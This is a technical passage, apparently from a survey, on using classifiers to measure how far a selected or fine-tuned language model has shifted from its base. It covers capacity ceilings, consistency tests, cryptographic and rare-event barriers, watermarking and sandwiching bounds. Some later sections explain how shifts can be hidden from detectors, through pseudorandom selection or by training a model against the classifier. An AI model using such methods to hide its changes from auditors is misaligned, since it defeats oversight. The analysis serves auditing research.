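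The method was tested on Gaussians, digits, simulated pendulums and embeddings of encyclopedia articles, with divergences of up to about 19 nats for the article embeddings. It lowered the average error in most settings, with some clear exceptions.

They also give lower bounds on the width of a confidence interval for such an average, but one of these can't hold in general. Under that bound, even when both distributions in the ratio are known, the width is usually at least the sum of the evaluation distribution's KL divergences from them, minus $2\ln N$. But if the ratio always lies between ½ and 2, the mean log-ratio lies between −0.69 and 0.69, so an interval of width 1.39 is valid however large those divergences are.

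### Shared features and bounded ratios

Another approach maps $p$ and $q$ into a shared feature space to bring them closer. An invertible map leaves the ratio at each point unchanged, because the same correction for stretching appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. Srivastava and colleagues point out that such a map therefore can't bring the distributions closer. It can only change how they differ, which may explain the poor results in the table. A map that isn't invertible can bring them closer, but only by discarding some of the difference the analyst wanted to measure.

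Xu and colleagues avoid the large gap between $p$ and $q$ by estimating the ratio of $p$ to an equal mixture of the two. This ratio is bounded and easier to estimate than $p/q$. They report that even for one-dimensional Gaussians, a direct estimate of $p/q$ can fall far below the true value where $q$ is almost zero.

The bounded ratio doesn't help much with KL, however. Recovering $r = p/q$ from it requires inverting $2r/(1+r)$, which equals 1.9998 when $r$ is 10,000 and 1.9996 when $r$ is 5,000. An error of 0.0002 in the bounded ratio can therefore change the estimate of $p/q$ by a factor of two. The bounded ratio is better used for what it measures directly, such as whether the generator misses some region entirely.

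### Intermediate distributions for text

Most of these results are for Gaussians or images, where blending two samples gives a reasonable third one. With text, splicing half of one answer onto half of another produces a passage that changes subject in the middle. A classifier could easily recognise such passages, which defeats the purpose of an intermediate distribution.

Mixtures of $p$ and $q$ always give natural text, because each output comes from $p$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $q$ otherwise. If $\lambda$ takes the values 1, ½, ¼ and so on, each mixture is at most twice as likely as the next to produce any given output. But the chain has to end at $q$, and the last step is small only if $\lambda$ is below roughly one over the largest values of $p/q$. For a shift of 20 nats, the last mixture would take only about one output in 485 million from $p$. If $\lambda$ gets down to $1/N$,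 the last step requires distinguishing $q$ from the contaminated base $\tilde q$ of McAllester and Stratos, which cannot be done reliably with $N$ samples. All the methods here use samples from $p$ and $q$, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes, and rearranging those samples adds no information.

Best-of-$k$ does add information when the analyst has the score, because she then knows the ratio and doesn't have to learn it. Suppose $p$ is a model trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward model, and let $b$ be best-of-16 from the base with the same reward. If scores don't tie,

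$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}\right] + \ln 16 + 15\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ln u(x)]$$

where $u(x)$ is the output's rank among base outputs. The analyst can estimate the ranks by scoring a large batch of base outputs, and the classifier only has to learn the ratio of $p$ to $b$. If the trained model mostly produces outputs that a good best-of-$k$ would also have chosen, with some other $k$ in place of 16 if necessary, the remaining gap is small.

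Reinforcement learning had a high KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that much of its shift from the base has little to do with the score. An intermediate distribution chosen only by score can't bridge that part of the shift, so the classifier would still have to compare distributions separated by most of the original gap.

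## How classifier capacity caps the measured divergence

Intermediate distributions help when a shift is too large for the available samples. But a classifier can understate even a small shift if no setting of its parameters produces the true density ratio, no matter how many samples the analyst collects.

### Restricted critics

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of critics that a given architecture, choice of input features and training procedure can produce. The variational bound holds for every critic, but it equals the divergence only at $T = f'(r)$. If $\mathcal F$ contains neither that critic nor others arbitrarily close to it, the analyst can obtain at most

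$$D_{f,\mathcal F}(p\|q) = \sup_{T\in\mathcal F}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[f^*(T(x))]\Big\} < D_f(p\|q)$$

In *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, Liu and Chaudhuri (2018) call the left side the *restricted f-divergence*. They point out that f-GANs minimise this quantity in practice because the critic is a neural network with a fixed architecture.

The gap between the restricted and the true divergence is the smallest Bregman error, $\mathbb{E}_q[B_f(r,\hat r)]$, that any ratio in the class achieves. This gap doesn't depend on the sample size. Collecting more data moves the estimate towards $D_{f,\mathcal F}$, but narrowing the gap requires a larger or better-chosen $\mathcal F$.

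### Best-of-16 with a coarse classifier

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether an output scores in the upper half of the base distribution. Half of base outputs and all but one in 65,536 best-of-16 winners score in the upper half. The best density ratio this classifier can give is therefore 2 in the upper half and 0.00003 in the lower half. The logarithm of that ratio averages 0.693 nats over winners, while the true divergence is 1.835 nats.

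With 1,000 training outputs of each kind, the estimate would typically fall within about 0.03 nats of 0.693, which is not the true divergence. With 100,000 of each, it would fall within 0.003 nats of the same wrong value.

The classifier passes all the earlier checks. It assigns a probability of ⅔ to outputs in the upper half, and two thirds of the pooled samples there are winners, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its ratios average 1 over the base, and the plug-in, NWJ and Donsker–Varadhan estimates agree. The held-out cross-entropy settles at 0.477, with no sign that a better classifier would reach 0.273. A second classifier trained on the same input finds no difference between the reweighted base and the winners.

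The ceiling does show up when $n$ varies:

| Selection | True KL (nats) | Upper-half classifier (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 0.459 |
| Best-of-8 | 1.204 | 0.668 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 5.932 | 0.693 |

This classifier can never report more than $\ln 2$, because none of its ratios exceeds 2.

A classifier can also fail to detect the shift completely. Suppose the score measures factual accuracy, the classifier receives only the length of each answer, and length and accuracy are independent in the base. Selecting for accuracy then leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged, so the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every answer and the estimated divergence is zero, whether the selection is best-of-16 or best-of-a-million. This classifier is perfectly calibrated and has a stable loss of 0.693.

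### What a linear critic measures

A cheap way to build a text classifier is to run each output through a fixed network, take a list of features $\varphi(x)$ from it, and fit a logit that is linear in those features. Liu and Chaudhuri worked out what such a critic can measure. If the weights can take any value,

$$D_{f,\mathcal F}(p\|q) = \inf\Big\{D_f(p'\|q)\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{p'}[\varphi] = \mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]\Big\}$$

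The right side is the smallest divergence from the base among all distributions $p'$ with the same feature means as the selected outputs. A linear critic therefore measures the smallest shift that would explain the observed means. If selection leaves the means unchanged, the result is zero, even if the distribution changed in other ways.

One good feature can be enough for a classifier to measure nearly all of the divergence. Suppose the rank $u$ is the only feature in the best-of-16 example. Winners have a mean rank of 16/17, and the closest distribution to the base with that mean has a density almost exactly proportional to $e^{17u}$. Its KL divergence from the base is $\ln 17 - 1 = 1.833$ nats, 0.002 below the true value, even though the critic is linear in $u$ and the true log density ratio is $15 \ln u$ plus a constant.

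A feature loosely related to the score captures much less of the divergence. Suppose the feature and the score are jointly Gaussian over base outputs, with a correlation of 0.3. Best-of-16 raises the mean score by 1.77 standard deviations, so it raises the feature's mean by 0.53 of its own standard deviation. The smallest KL divergence that produces this change is $0.53^2/2 = 0.14$ nats, less than a tenth of the true divergence. Text classifiers probably often have this problem, because a classifier that can't detect what the score measures may still detect something correlated with it.

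Limiting the size of the weights, as regularisation does, lowers the ceiling again. If the weight vector has length at most $R$, the formula becomes

$$D_{f,\mathcal F}(p\|q) = \inf_{p'}\Big\{R\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{p'}[\varphi]\big\| + D_f(p'\|q)\Big\}$$

Now $p'$ can miss the observed means, with a penalty of $R$ per unit of mismatch. With rank as the only feature and a slope of at most 5, the divergence falls from 1.833 nats to 1.32.

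These formulas describe the critic that maximises the divergence bound. Logistic regression on the same features optimises a different objective, so its NWJ value is at most the formula's value. The general theorem also requires $\mathcal F$ to be convex, meaning that the average of any two critics in the class is also in the class. Networks of a fixed size usually don't form a convex class, because the average of two networks with $k$ neurons each generally requires $2k$ neurons.

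### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

The standard analysis splits the error of a neural estimate into two parts. *Approximation error* is the gap between the true divergence and the best value attainable in $\mathcal F$. *Estimation error* is the gap between that best value and the estimate from a finite sample. A larger network reduces approximation error but fits noise more easily.

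Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, bound both parts for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and $n$ samples from each distribution. For KL, chi-squared and squared Hellinger, the expected error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

If the width grows in proportion to the sample size, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, which they prove is the best possible rate for KL. With a fixed width, the first term remains however large $n$ becomes. Earlier results avoided this term by assumption; Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, assume that the class contains the true ratio when deriving their rates.

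The rate depends on strong assumptions. The main result assumes that the data lie in a bounded region and that the log-ratio is smooth enough for its Fourier transform to have little weight at high frequencies. A sufficient condition is that both log-densities have about $d/2 + 3$ bounded derivatives, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For embeddings with 4,096 dimensions, that means 2,051 derivatives. Best-of-16 fails the condition even in one dimension, because its log-ratio falls to minus infinity at the bottom rank. This probably matters little in practice, since almost no winners rank that low.

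The bound also has factors that the short formula leaves out. The sampling term includes a factor of $d^{3/2}$, so with 4,096 dimensions it takes about 69 billion samples to bring $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ down to 1. Another constant depends on an upper limit $M$ on the divergence and the roughness of the log-ratio, which is why the result doesn't conflict with the $\ln N$ limit. If the analyst doesn't know $M$, the sampling term is also multiplied by $(\ln k)^7$, or about 750,000 for a thousand neurons. The theorem shows that a growing network can eventually find the right answer for smooth problems, but it doesn't give the size of the gap for a particular text classifier.

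Total variation is harder for this method because the best critic jumps from one value to another where the ratio crosses 1, and smooth networks approximate jumps poorly. Even in the most favourable case that Sreekumar and Goldfeld consider, their bound for ten-dimensional data shrinks only as $n^{-1/26}$, so halving it takes about 67 million times as much data. Estimating the log-ratio and then applying a threshold avoids approximating the jump.

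*Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences* (Sreekumar, Zhang and Goldfeld, 2021), the earlier conference paper, gives a lower bound which suggests that much faster approximation isn't possible in general. For some functions in the paper's smoothness class, the error of the best $k$-neuron network falls hardly faster than $1/\sqrt k$ when $d$ is large, so halving it takes nearly four times as many neurons.

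Both papers assume that training finds the best critic in the class. Sreekumar and colleagues mention in a footnote that in practice there is also an *optimisation error*, which they leave for future work. When an analyst evaluates the NWJ bound on fresh samples, all three errors lower the expected estimate: the class may not contain the optimal critic, the critic that scores best on the training sample may not be the best in the class, and gradient descent may stop before reaching the critic that scores best on that sample.

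### Neural-net distance

A small $\mathcal F$ also has an advantage. If the critic can be any function at all, two finite samples from the same continuous distribution look completely different, because they have no points in common. Their empirical Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$, the maximum. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, therefore studied a weaker measure, the *neural-net distance*:

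$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_p[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_q[D(x)]\big|$$

Here $\mathcal F$ contains networks with $w$ parameters and outputs between 0 and 1. If it contained every function with outputs in that range, the distance would equal the total variation distance.

Arora and colleagues prove that samples of size about

$$N \approx \frac{c\,w\ln(Lw/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

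are enough to estimate this distance to within $\epsilon$ with high probability, where $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how fast the output changes with the parameters. The proof picks a finite grid of parameter settings so fine that every network behaves almost like one on the grid. For any single network, the sample averages are close to the true ones except with a tiny probability. The logarithm of the number of grid points grows only slightly faster than $w$, so with $N$ samples the averages are probably close for every grid network at once, and hence for every network in the class. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) adds lower bounds on how accurately any method can estimate the distance from finite samples.

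The same theorem implies that the networks in $\mathcal F$ can distinguish a distribution from the uniform distribution over $N$ stored samples from it by at most $\epsilon$. Training the classifier on more fresh samples doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the classifier's number of parameters.

Suppose a base model writes paragraphs with an entropy of 200 nats, and the selected model only replays a billion stored paragraphs from it. If $c$ times the logarithm comes to 10, a billion paragraphs are enough to limit every network with a million parameters to an accuracy of at most 55%, which corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.1$. Yet the KL divergence is about the entropy minus the logarithm of the number of stored paragraphs, $200 - 20.7 \approx 179$ nats, and TV is almost 1.

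An analyst could detect this particular case without a better network by counting exact repeats. A sample of 37,000 from a billion equally likely paragraphs has about a 50% chance of containing one, while the base model would almost never repeat a paragraph. Counting repeats requires comparing outputs with each other, which a classifier that scores one output at a time cannot do.

### Curves against model size and data

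To look for a ceiling, an analyst can train classifiers of several sizes, each on several amounts of data, and plot the held-out NWJ value. If the value rises with more data at a fixed size, estimation error was lowering it. If it rises with size at a fixed amount of data, the smaller classifiers were too limited, or larger ones are easier to train. A large network can score worse than a small one by overfitting, so varying size alone can produce a misleading peak.

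In the best-of-16 example, dividing the base ranks into equal bins gives a simple measure of capacity. With unlimited data, the estimates are:

| Number of bins | KL estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 1.79 |

Each rise in the curve shows that the previous classifier's capacity limited the estimate, and here the curve flattens near the true value of 1.835. But a flat curve alone is weak evidence that the estimate has reached the true divergence, because the input can also limit it. If answer length is the only input and is independent of the score, networks of every size give zero. If length is loosely correlated with the score, the curve levels off at the divergence between the two length distributions. Varying only the number of parameters doesn't reveal this problem, so the curve should also cover different features and pretrained networks.

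### Planted shifts and exact log-probabilities

The analyst can test the whole procedure by creating a shift whose divergence is known. She applies best-of-$n$ to the base with a score she chooses, computes the divergence as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and checks how much of it the classifier recovers. Repeating this for several values of $n$ would immediately show that the upper-half classifier falls short, as in the first table. The outputs need to be long and varied enough that repeats are rare, or the formula will overestimate the divergence.

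An estimator that is accurate on one planted shift may be inaccurate on another. Song and Ermon tested estimators on 20-dimensional Gaussian pairs whose mutual information they raised in steps of 2 nats during training. They then cubed one variable in each pair, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged because cubing is invertible. An estimator built on normalising flows, networks that model each density explicitly, was the most accurate on the original data but did poorly on the cubed data.

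The choice of planted score matters because a classifier may recover nearly all of a shift towards longer answers and almost none of a shift towards correct proofs. The analyst should plant shifts that resemble the suspected selection and some that are harder to detect, but a real selection process may act on a property that none of these shifts covers.

When both models' log-probabilities are available, analysts can compare the classifier's estimate directly with the average log-ratio over selected outputs. For best-of-16 with 1,000 winners, that average has a standard error of only 0.03 nats, so a classifier estimate of 0.693 would clearly be too low. This is the most convincing diagnostic, but it requires log-probabilities that make the classifier unnecessary. Analysts can still use it on open models to choose a classifier for closed ones, though the closed model may have shifted in a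 different way.

### Self-consistency tests

When the true value is unknown, an estimator can still contradict itself. Song and Ermon propose three tests based on properties of mutual information:

- Independence: if two variables are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- Data processing: transforming the variables shouldn't raise the estimate, and adding a feature computed from a variable already included shouldn't change it.
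- Additivity: two independent copies of a pair should give twice the estimate for one.

The tests used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, where one variable was an image and the other its top $t$ rows. Most methods gave zero when no rows were visible, and the estimates didn't fall as $t$ grew. The exception was a generative method, which fits a model to each distribution and compares the fitted densities.

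The data-processing test adds a second copy of the same image with three fewer rows visible. The copy contributes no new information, so the ratio of the new estimate to the old one should be 1. Most of the classifier-like methods did well, but the one trained on the Donsker–Varadhan bound did poorly on digits, and the generative method did poorly on photographs.

The additivity test was the hardest for the classifier-like methods. The estimate for two independent images should be double the estimate for one. It doubled only when very few rows were visible, if at all, and the ratio of the two estimates fell towards 1 as the number of visible rows $t$ grew. Song and Ermon suggest initialisation and saturation of the training objective as possible causes. The generative method passed this test almost perfectly, but no method passed all three tests.

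All three tests can be adapted to selection. Comparing two fresh sets of base outputs should give an estimate of zero, and adding a feature computed from text the classifier already receives shouldn't change the estimate. To test additivity, the analyst joins answers to two independently drawn prompts and compares selected pairs with base pairs. The estimate should double, which for best-of-16 means rising from 1.835 to 3.67 nats. If it stays near 1.8 for pairs, the estimator has hit a ceiling.

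Song and Ermon call the conditions necessary but "obviously not sufficient", and the coarse classifiers show why. The upper-half classifier gives 0.693 nats for one answer and 1.386 for a pair if it is told which half each answer falls in. It gives zero for two base samples, and redundant features don't change its estimate, so it passes every test. The length classifier also passes, with an estimate of zero for both one answer and a pair. In general, a calibrated classifier that uses all the information in some fixed feature returns the exact KL divergence between that feature's two distributions. Because this is itself a divergence, it satisfies every consistency property that divergences have.

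### High and low estimates

To show that a distribution has shifted, an analyst needs only one critic, however crude, that separates fresh samples from the two distributions. If the held-out NWJ estimate is 0.69 nats with a standard error of 0.05, then the divergence is at least about 0.6 nats with roughly 95% confidence, and it could be far higher.

Showing that two distributions are close would require ruling out that any critic, including those outside $\mathcal F$, can separate them. A tiny shift would give an estimate of 0.02 nats, but so would best-of-16 selection measured with the wrong features, and perhaps the model that replays a billion paragraphs. Narrow error bars don't help distinguish these cases. Cryptographic constructions can even hide a large shift from every efficient classifier.

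An upper limit on the divergence has to come from something other than a classifier, such as log-probabilities or knowledge of the selection process. If an auditor can verify that a company used best-of-16 and nothing more, the KL divergence is at most 1.835 nats.

A low estimate is even weaker evidence of a small divergence when someone has trained a model to produce it. Arora and colleagues prove that for any target distribution, there is a mixture of roughly $w\ln w/\epsilon^2$ generators that no discriminator with $w$ parameters can tell from the target more than about $\epsilon$ better than by guessing. The generators need to be able to produce outputs arbitrarily close to any given one, but the mixture doesn't have to match the target distribution. If a developer uses a classifier's estimate as a training penalty, the model can lower the penalty by replacing shifts that the classifier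 detects with ones it can't.

### When a restricted measure is enough

An analyst may not care about differences that no classifier in $\mathcal F$ can detect. For example, Arora and colleagues argue that if the human visual cortex behaves like a network of moderate capacity, a small neural-net distance could be enough for generated images to look realistic, even if the generator never learned the true distribution.

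If $\mathcal F$ contains a function that equals 1 on harmful outputs and 0 on all others, selection can change the frequency of harm by at most $d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)$. A restricted KL gives a similar limit if $\mathcal F$ contains every critic that takes one value on harmful outputs and another elsewhere. For example, with a restricted KL of 0.05 nats, a harm that occurs in 1% of base outputs can occur in at most about 5.5% of selected ones.

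However, the analyst needs the restricted divergence, and training a network gives only a lower bound on it, because training may miss a better critic in $\mathcal F$. For linear critics on fixed features, maximising the KL bound over the weights is a concave problem, so a standard solver can find the best critic for the sample, which leaves only sampling error. This makes a small, explicit $\mathcal F$ attractive when its features capture the harms in question.

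Counting is still the better choice for one known harm. The restricted measure is more useful when the analyst is worried about a family of harms and can't list them all in advance, but some function in $\mathcal F$ could recognise them.

Human perception is less clearly the right limit for text. A reader may find nothing wrong with a generated program that leaks passwords when run, and a classifier that receives only the source code may miss the flaw too. Adding the results of running the program to the input would allow a classifier in $\mathcal F$ to detect this kind of harm, while adding neurons might not.

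## Shifts that no efficient classifier detects

A classifier's capacity limits how large an estimate it can produce, and a larger network or a more informative input can raise that limit. Some shifts go undetected anyway, either because detecting them would take more computation than anyone has or because they affect too few outputs to appear in a sample.

### The pseudorandom barrier

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast, deterministic function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from random bits. "Fast" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the seed. A test may have some advantage over guessing, but that advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the seed's length.

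*Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) uses such a generator to show that no fast method can estimate density ratios accurately for arbitrary distributions. Let the base be uniform over strings of $d$ bits. If the selected strings are also uniform, every ratio is 1, but if they are outputs of the generator, the ratio is exponential in $d$ on practically every selected string. A fast algorithm that receives only samples can't tell these cases apart, so it can't give the right ratios in both.

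For example, a generator with a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output can reach at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ strings over which the base is uniform. If no two seeds give the same string, each selected string has probability $2^{-128}$ instead of $2^{-256}$. Its density ratio is then $2^{128}$, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and the KL divergence is 128 bits, or 88.7 nats. If some seeds collide, the KL divergence is larger. TV is almost exactly 1.

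A trained classifier would still output about 0.5 for every string, so the estimated divergence would be about zero. A classifier that tries every seed and checks whether any produces the string would be nearly perfect, but at a billion billion seeds per second it would take about 11 trillion years. Detecting the shift by counting repeats, which worked for the model that replayed a billion paragraphs, would require about $2\times10^{19}$ strings.

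More training data doesn't help either. The analyst can produce any amount of labelled data by running the generator and drawing random bits. Producing the data, training a network on it and classifying one new string would together make a fast test, and by definition no fast test works. This argument applies to every architecture and training method that needs only a feasible amount of computation.

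### What the barrier assumes

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. According to the primer *Pseudorandom Generators*, they exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast algorithm could check whether some seed produces a given string. For a fixed length such as 128 bits, the claim means in practice that nobody knows a test that takes much less computation than trying the seeds.

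*A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) describes the converse result, that one can build a pseudorandom generator from any two distributions that are easy to sample, far apart and indistinguishable to every fast test. Hidden shifts between models that can be sampled efficiently are therefore possible exactly when such generators exist. A counting argument shows that hidden shifts exist without any assumption, but the distributions it gives cannot be sampled efficiently.

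Gopalan and colleagues note that the example extends to non-uniform bases with enough entropy. Ordinary sampling software comes close to this case. Suppose a base model writes paragraphs with an entropy of 200 nats, or 289 bits, and the software makes all its random choices with a cryptographic generator that has a 128-bit seed. The sampled paragraphs have at most 128 bits of entropy, so their KL divergence from the model's ideal distribution is at least about 160 bits. This divergence doesn't show up in the log-probabilities that the software reports, because they are computed from the ideal distribution.

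That divergence is enormous, but it doesn't matter for harms that a fast program can recognise in an output. Such a harm must be about equally common with real and pseudorandom choices, or the program could tell the two apart. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, suggest on similar grounds that full statistical closeness may be too strong a goal for generative models. A model that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from its target should be good enough for any later use that runs in polynomial time. The argument doesn't cover a property that only someone with the seed can recognise.

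### Best-of-16 on a score that looks random

Selection can hide a shift in the same way. A *pseudorandom function* takes a secret key and an output and returns a number between 0 and 1. Without the key, the numbers look like independent random draws, one for each distinct output. Best-of-16 selection can use this number as the score, with one fixed key.

Someone with the key can rank the outputs as usual, and for them the ratio is $16u^{15}$, the KL divergence is 1.835 nats and the best accuracy is 0.890. To someone without the key, each of 16 distinct candidates is equally likely to have the highest score, so the winner looks like a random draw from the base. Studying earlier winners doesn't help, because one output's score can't be used to predict another's.

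This works only if base outputs rarely repeat. Let $\delta$ again be the base probability of the most likely output. A training set of 1,000 winners and 1,000 base outputs involves 17,000 draws from the base, counting the rejected candidates. A classifier can distinguish a test winner from a base output only if one of the winner's 16 candidates matches one of those draws or another of the 16. The probability of a match is at most about $272{,}000\,\delta$, and the accuracy exceeds one half by at most half of that. If $\delta$ is one in a billion, no feasible classifier can be more than about 50.01% accurate.

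Now suppose the base has only 100 equally likely answers. The KL divergence is still about 1.83 nats, but the top-scoring answer appears about 149 times among 1,000 winners, compared with about 10 times among 1,000 base outputs. A table of answer frequencies would reveal the selection.

People use this kind of selection to mark where content came from. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) draw several candidate images and pick one with a keyed score. Averaged over keys, this leaves the distribution of a single image unchanged. Candidates with similar content share a score, which would give candidates unequal chances of being picked, so the method adjusts for how many share each score. A detector with the key can find the shift easily. With 32 candidates, its AUC was 0.920 on a single image and 1.000 on batches of ten.

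An analyst would have many outputs selected with the same key, and an average over keys implies little about those. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, defines the stronger property of *undetectability*, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even after many queries. The definition has to be computational because undetectability against unlimited computation is impossible. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) likewise claims only computational indistinguishability for text selected with a hash function, and only when the model's output has enough entropy.

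The no-repeats condition applies to whatever the score depends on, which may be only part of the output. In *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2024) score candidate texts by hashing short runs of tokens, typically four or five. They prove that the text distribution stays the same if the hashed values are independent across candidates, but acknowledge that some models violate this assumption badly. Short phrases recur far more often than whole paragraphs, so with a fixed key a classifier might learn which phrases raise the score.

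So selection can be hidden, but typical selection is probably much easier to detect. Developers train reward models on labelled comparisons, so a network has already learned the score from examples, and a similar network could probably learn it again from winners and base outputs. A score that looked random would also be useless for improving answers.

### Rare shifts

A shift can escape a classifier without any cryptography if it affects very few outputs. Suppose 1 selected output in 10,000 comes from a region $A$ with base probability $10^{-12}$, and the selected distribution otherwise matches the base. The density ratio in $A$ is $10^{-4}/10^{-12} = 10^8$. TV is 0.0001, and the KL divergence is about

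$$10^{-4}\ln 10^8 - 10^{-4} = 0.0017 \text{ nats}$$

The second term comes from the slightly lower probability of all the other outputs. The divergences themselves are small here, so even a perfect estimate would look reassuring.

A sample has to contain a case before any method can find it:

| Selected outputs drawn | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
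| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Even with exact log-probabilities, the analyst would still have to draw an output in $A$ to observe its log-ratio of 18.4.

Someone who already knows what to look for needs about 30,000 selected outputs to detect the shift. A single case among them would be strong evidence, since the chance of finding one among 30,000 base outputs is 3 in 100 million. The accuracy test needs about 620 million test outputs for 80% power, because the best possible accuracy is 0.50005. The classifier can only guess on ordinary outputs, and the noise from those guesses hides the few informative ones.

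If nobody knows what to look for, the classifier has to learn the region from examples. One strange output isn't enough, because almost any long text has a tiny probability under the base. Ten cases in 100,000 might be enough if they have something obvious in common, but learning to recognise them perfectly would lower the average cross-entropy by only 0.000035, from 0.69315 to 0.69311, which is only a weak training signal. Inspecting the highest-scoring held-out outputs by hand seems more useful here than any average.

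The size of the ratio is even harder to establish. If none of a million base outputs falls in a region fixed in advance, the region's base probability is below $3\times10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. If the region's selected probability is known to be 0.0001, this bound implies a ratio of at least 33. Showing from samples alone that the ratio is near $10^8$ would take trillions of base outputs.

### Training against the classifier

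In the cases so far, nobody chose the selected distribution with the classifier in mind. But a developer could train a model for a high score and also penalise it whenever a particular classifier detects a shift.

The NWJ value on fresh outputs from the finished model is still a lower bound in expectation, but it may become useless. A classifier that is given only whether an output ranks in the upper or lower half of the base can't distinguish the base from a model that produces each half equally often but applies best-of-16 *within* each half. That model's KL divergence from the base is 1.835 nats, exactly as for ordinary best-of-16. On its outputs, the classifier trained on ordinary best-of-16 has an NWJ value of −4.85, which is uninformative because KL divergence is never negative.

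Adversarial training updates the classifier as the model changes, so the model can't exploit one fixed set of weights for long. The final discriminator is still a poor way to measure the shift, because it outputs 0.5 everywhere at the intended equilibrium and may lag behind the latest change to the model before then.

Training a fresh classifier on outputs from the finished model restores sensitivity to anything the old classifier missed because of its particular weights or outdated training data. In the example, a fresh classifier that receives the exact rank can measure the full 1.835 nats, but one that receives only the half still measures zero, however often the analyst retrains it. Retraining also doesn't make rare cases more common. If the developer keeps training new classifiers and adjusting the model until a fresh one finds nothing, the model has been optimised against the whole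 measuring procedure.

Arora and colleagues proved that a large enough mixture of generators can fool any discriminator of a given size, which left open whether a bigger discriminator would succeed. Chen and colleagues show that a bigger one can also fail, assuming that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Under this assumption, they construct a generator network of constant depth and polynomial size that fools every discriminator of polynomial size whose output doesn't change too steeply, even if the discriminator is much larger than the generator.

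The generator's output still stays far from its target in *Wasserstein distance*, the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function with slope at most 1. So reaching the optimum of adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the target distribution, even with unlimited data and a perfect search over discriminators of polynomial size.

They also tested a small case. A generator expanded a random 50-bit seed into 200 bits, each computed from five seed bits. The target was 200 uniform bits, so the KL divergence is at least 150 bits. They trained new discriminators with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, and the test loss stayed worse than guessing for all of them. Ordinary training therefore misses this shift, but a 50-bit seed has only about $10^{15}$ values, so a determined analyst who knew the construction could search them all and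 might detect it.

Chen and colleagues think that natural training is quite unlikely to produce such a generator. Proving that an explicit generator fools discriminators is also hard. Even for discriminators of constant depth and slightly more than linear size, an unconditional proof would imply a breakthrough on an old problem about the limits of simple circuits. A developer therefore can't expect a proof that every feasible classifier would fail to distinguish a model from its base.

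### Sandwiching bounds

Gopalan and colleagues respond to their barrier by giving up on accuracy for individual outputs. They choose a collection $\mathcal C$ of sets whose membership is easy to check, such as answers over 500 words, answers that contain code, or answers that some small network flags. They then ask for an estimated ratio $\hat r$ that is right in a specific sense on every set $C$ in the collection:

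$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r \mid C] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[\hat r \mid C] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[r \mid C]$$

The middle term is the average estimated ratio over selected outputs in $C$, which an analyst can compute. The left side equals $p(C)/q(C)$, the factor by which selection changed the frequency of $C$. If answers with code became ten times as common, the selected answers with code must have an average estimated ratio of at least 10. The right side prevents false alarms by requiring the average estimated ratio to be no higher than the average true ratio.

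For best-of-16, let $C$ be the top tenth of the base distribution. Selection makes outputs in $C$ 8.15 times as common, and the true ratio averages 9.75 over the winners in $C$, so the estimated ratio must average between 8.15 and 9.75 over those winners. A classifier whose only input is whether an output is in $C$ gives exactly the lower limit.

### Why multi-accuracy fails

A more obvious requirement is *multi-accuracy*, which means that reweighting the base by $\hat r$ should give every set in $\mathcal C$ the same probability it has after selection. Many ratios can satisfy this, and the maximum-entropy method picks the one whose reweighted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base. A linear critic whose features indicate membership in each set measures this smallest divergence.

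Gopalan and colleagues show with four possible outputs that this isn't enough. Each output is a pair of bits, and the sets in $\mathcal C$ fix the value of one bit:

| Output | Base | Selected | True ratio | Maximum-entropy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.56 |

After selection, each bit equals 1 with probability 5/8. The maximum-entropy method matches those two probabilities and treats the bits as independent. It therefore gives 11 the highest ratio, although selection left the probability of 11 unchanged, and it misses the increase in 01 and 10.

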